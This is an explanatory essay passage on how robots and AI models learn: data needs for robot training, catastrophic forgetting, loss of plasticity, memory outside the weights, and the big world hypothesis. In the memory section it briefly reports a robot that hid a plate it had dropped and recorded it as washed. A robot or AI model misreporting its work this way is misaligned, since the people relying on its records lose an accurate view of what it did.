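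The most direct challenge comes from the roboticist Eric Jang, who used to believe that household robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. In *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (2026), he writes that he now thinks a model can learn most of what it needs from other data, then learn to control a particular robot from a small amount of that robot's own data. He estimates that companies in 2026 typically use millions of hours of video filmed from a person's point of view, hundreds of thousands of hours from hand-held grippers, and tens of thousands of hours of teleoperation, and that they add only a few hours recorded on the robot itself for an impressive demonstration.

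The evidence currently favours Jang on how much robot data is needed. Training on human behaviour accounted for most of the success of Figure's robots in unfamiliar homes. But Jang's estimate includes tens of thousands of hours of teleoperation, and Levine would expect the human video to be much less useful without them. If Jang is right, Goldberg's 100,000 years greatly overstates how long robots will need to catch up.

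### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

Experience helps a machine only if it retains what it learns. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a neural network trains on something new. It happens because the same weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) serve many skills. For example, a model with a single weight might predict *y* = *wx*, where one task needs *w* = 2 and another needs *w* = 3. Training on the second task moves *w* to 3, so the model gets the first one wrong. A large network has room for both tasks, but ordinary training on the new one does nothing to protect the old one.

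Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which the network gradually loses its ability to learn anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested for it with a long series of small ImageNet tasks. In each one, a network had to learn to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses, before moving on to another pair. The 1,000 classes give

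1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

possible pairs. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy would mean that the network had become worse at learning. The networks reached up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th, they were doing about as badly as a linear network, a much simpler type, or worse.

In another experiment, a network started with five classes of images and received five more at a time until it had 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, so its earlier learning helped. After 40 classes it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting could not explain this, because the network kept training on the old classes.

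Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. A standard learning method did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. The changing friction was not the only cause, because the method also failed when the friction stayed the same. In that case, the robot improved for about 3 million steps, and then its performance collapsed until it was failing every attempt. Long training had itself damaged the network, leaving most of its artificial neurons inactive.

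The team's remedy was continual backpropagation, which works like ordinary training but also resets a tiny proportion of the least-used units to random starting values at each step, so the network always has some fresh ones. This eliminated the loss in the experiment with 100 classes and gave the best results on the pairs. The ant also needed a method that keeps the weights small, but with both methods it largely kept its ability to adapt.

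These experiments used small networks because repeating them on a large language model would have cost far too much. The remedy also protects new learning more than old knowledge. A rarely active unit might store something rarely needed, such as what to do in a flood.

Companies usually avoid both problems by freezing a model's weights before release. When they have enough new data, they often train a new model on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. People have milder versions of the same problems. Most adults who studied French at school have forgotten much of it, and few who start a language at 40 come to sound like native speakers. But adults can learn a new job without relearning everything they already know.

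### Memory, context and weight updates

A machine can also remember things without changing its weights, by saving notes or records outside the model. Better customer records helped the shop in Project Vend, and GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence released a memory system that lets its robots do jobs lasting more than ten minutes. This kind of memory depends on the machine recording events accurately. Levine describes a robot that noted down each plate it finished washing. It dropped one on the floor, drove forward so that the plate was out of sight, and recorded it as clean.

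Models can also learn from what they are currently reading or watching. GPT-6 Astra did far better on RoboDojo after studying recorded demonstrations, although it also had more steps. Understanding AI praised how well a model that Skild released in August 2026 learned new tasks from people. This learning is fast, but it disappears when the session ends unless someone saves it. It also seems to work better with good examples than with a model's own experience, since models hardly improved when they repeatedly played the board game that Epoch AI tested them on.

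Changing a model's weights during use is the approach closest to how people learn, and the least developed. Another Physical Intelligence method from March 2026 learns while the robot is practising, which π∗0.6 could not do. It needs only a few hours of data to speed up precise robot work, but it covers narrow skills. Most adults who start a new job keep improving until they are reliable enough to be useful. In his 2026 interview, Levine said it would be a major milestone for a robot to do this by itself in a setting it had not trained for, without getting stuck at around 50%.

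Levine, whose company would profit if he is right, expects robots to start improving through their own work within years, not decades. He had already told Patel in September 2025 that this could start "very soon". He thinks it will happen first in orderly workplaces, where robots are easier to introduce but have less to learn, and later in homes.

### The big world hypothesis

Even a machine that never forgot anything would have more to learn. The big world hypothesis of computer scientists Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton holds that the world always exceeds what any agent can store or compute, so an agent should never stop learning. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that an agent therefore has to choose what to take in, keep and discard.

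*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) argues that an agent can never represent everything going on around it, however large it grows, because it is part of the world it is trying to understand. The paper treats the world as a computer with unlimited memory and the agent as one program running on it. It proves that such an agent is in the same position as one that sees only part of an environment with infinitely many possible states. It therefore proposes judging agents by how well they keep adapting as they learn to predict new things, rather than by whether they arrive at a final solution.

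The same limit applies to people. A brain is part of the world too, and a taxi driver who stopped learning the streets in 1990 would get lost today. Under the hypothesis, neither people nor machines have a permanent lead. People are better at learning continuously from a few examples, without anyone labelling their attempts or retraining them overnight. Much of what a person knows is lost when they die, but machines can pool what they learn, keep exact recordings and pass everything on to a new copy.

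Landgrebe and Smith start from a similar premise, that no fixed sample can represent an open environment, and conclude that machines will never cope with such environments. Their argument is much stronger for a machine limited to the sample it had at release. If a machine can keep collecting new samples, its success depends on whether it learns faster than its environment changes.
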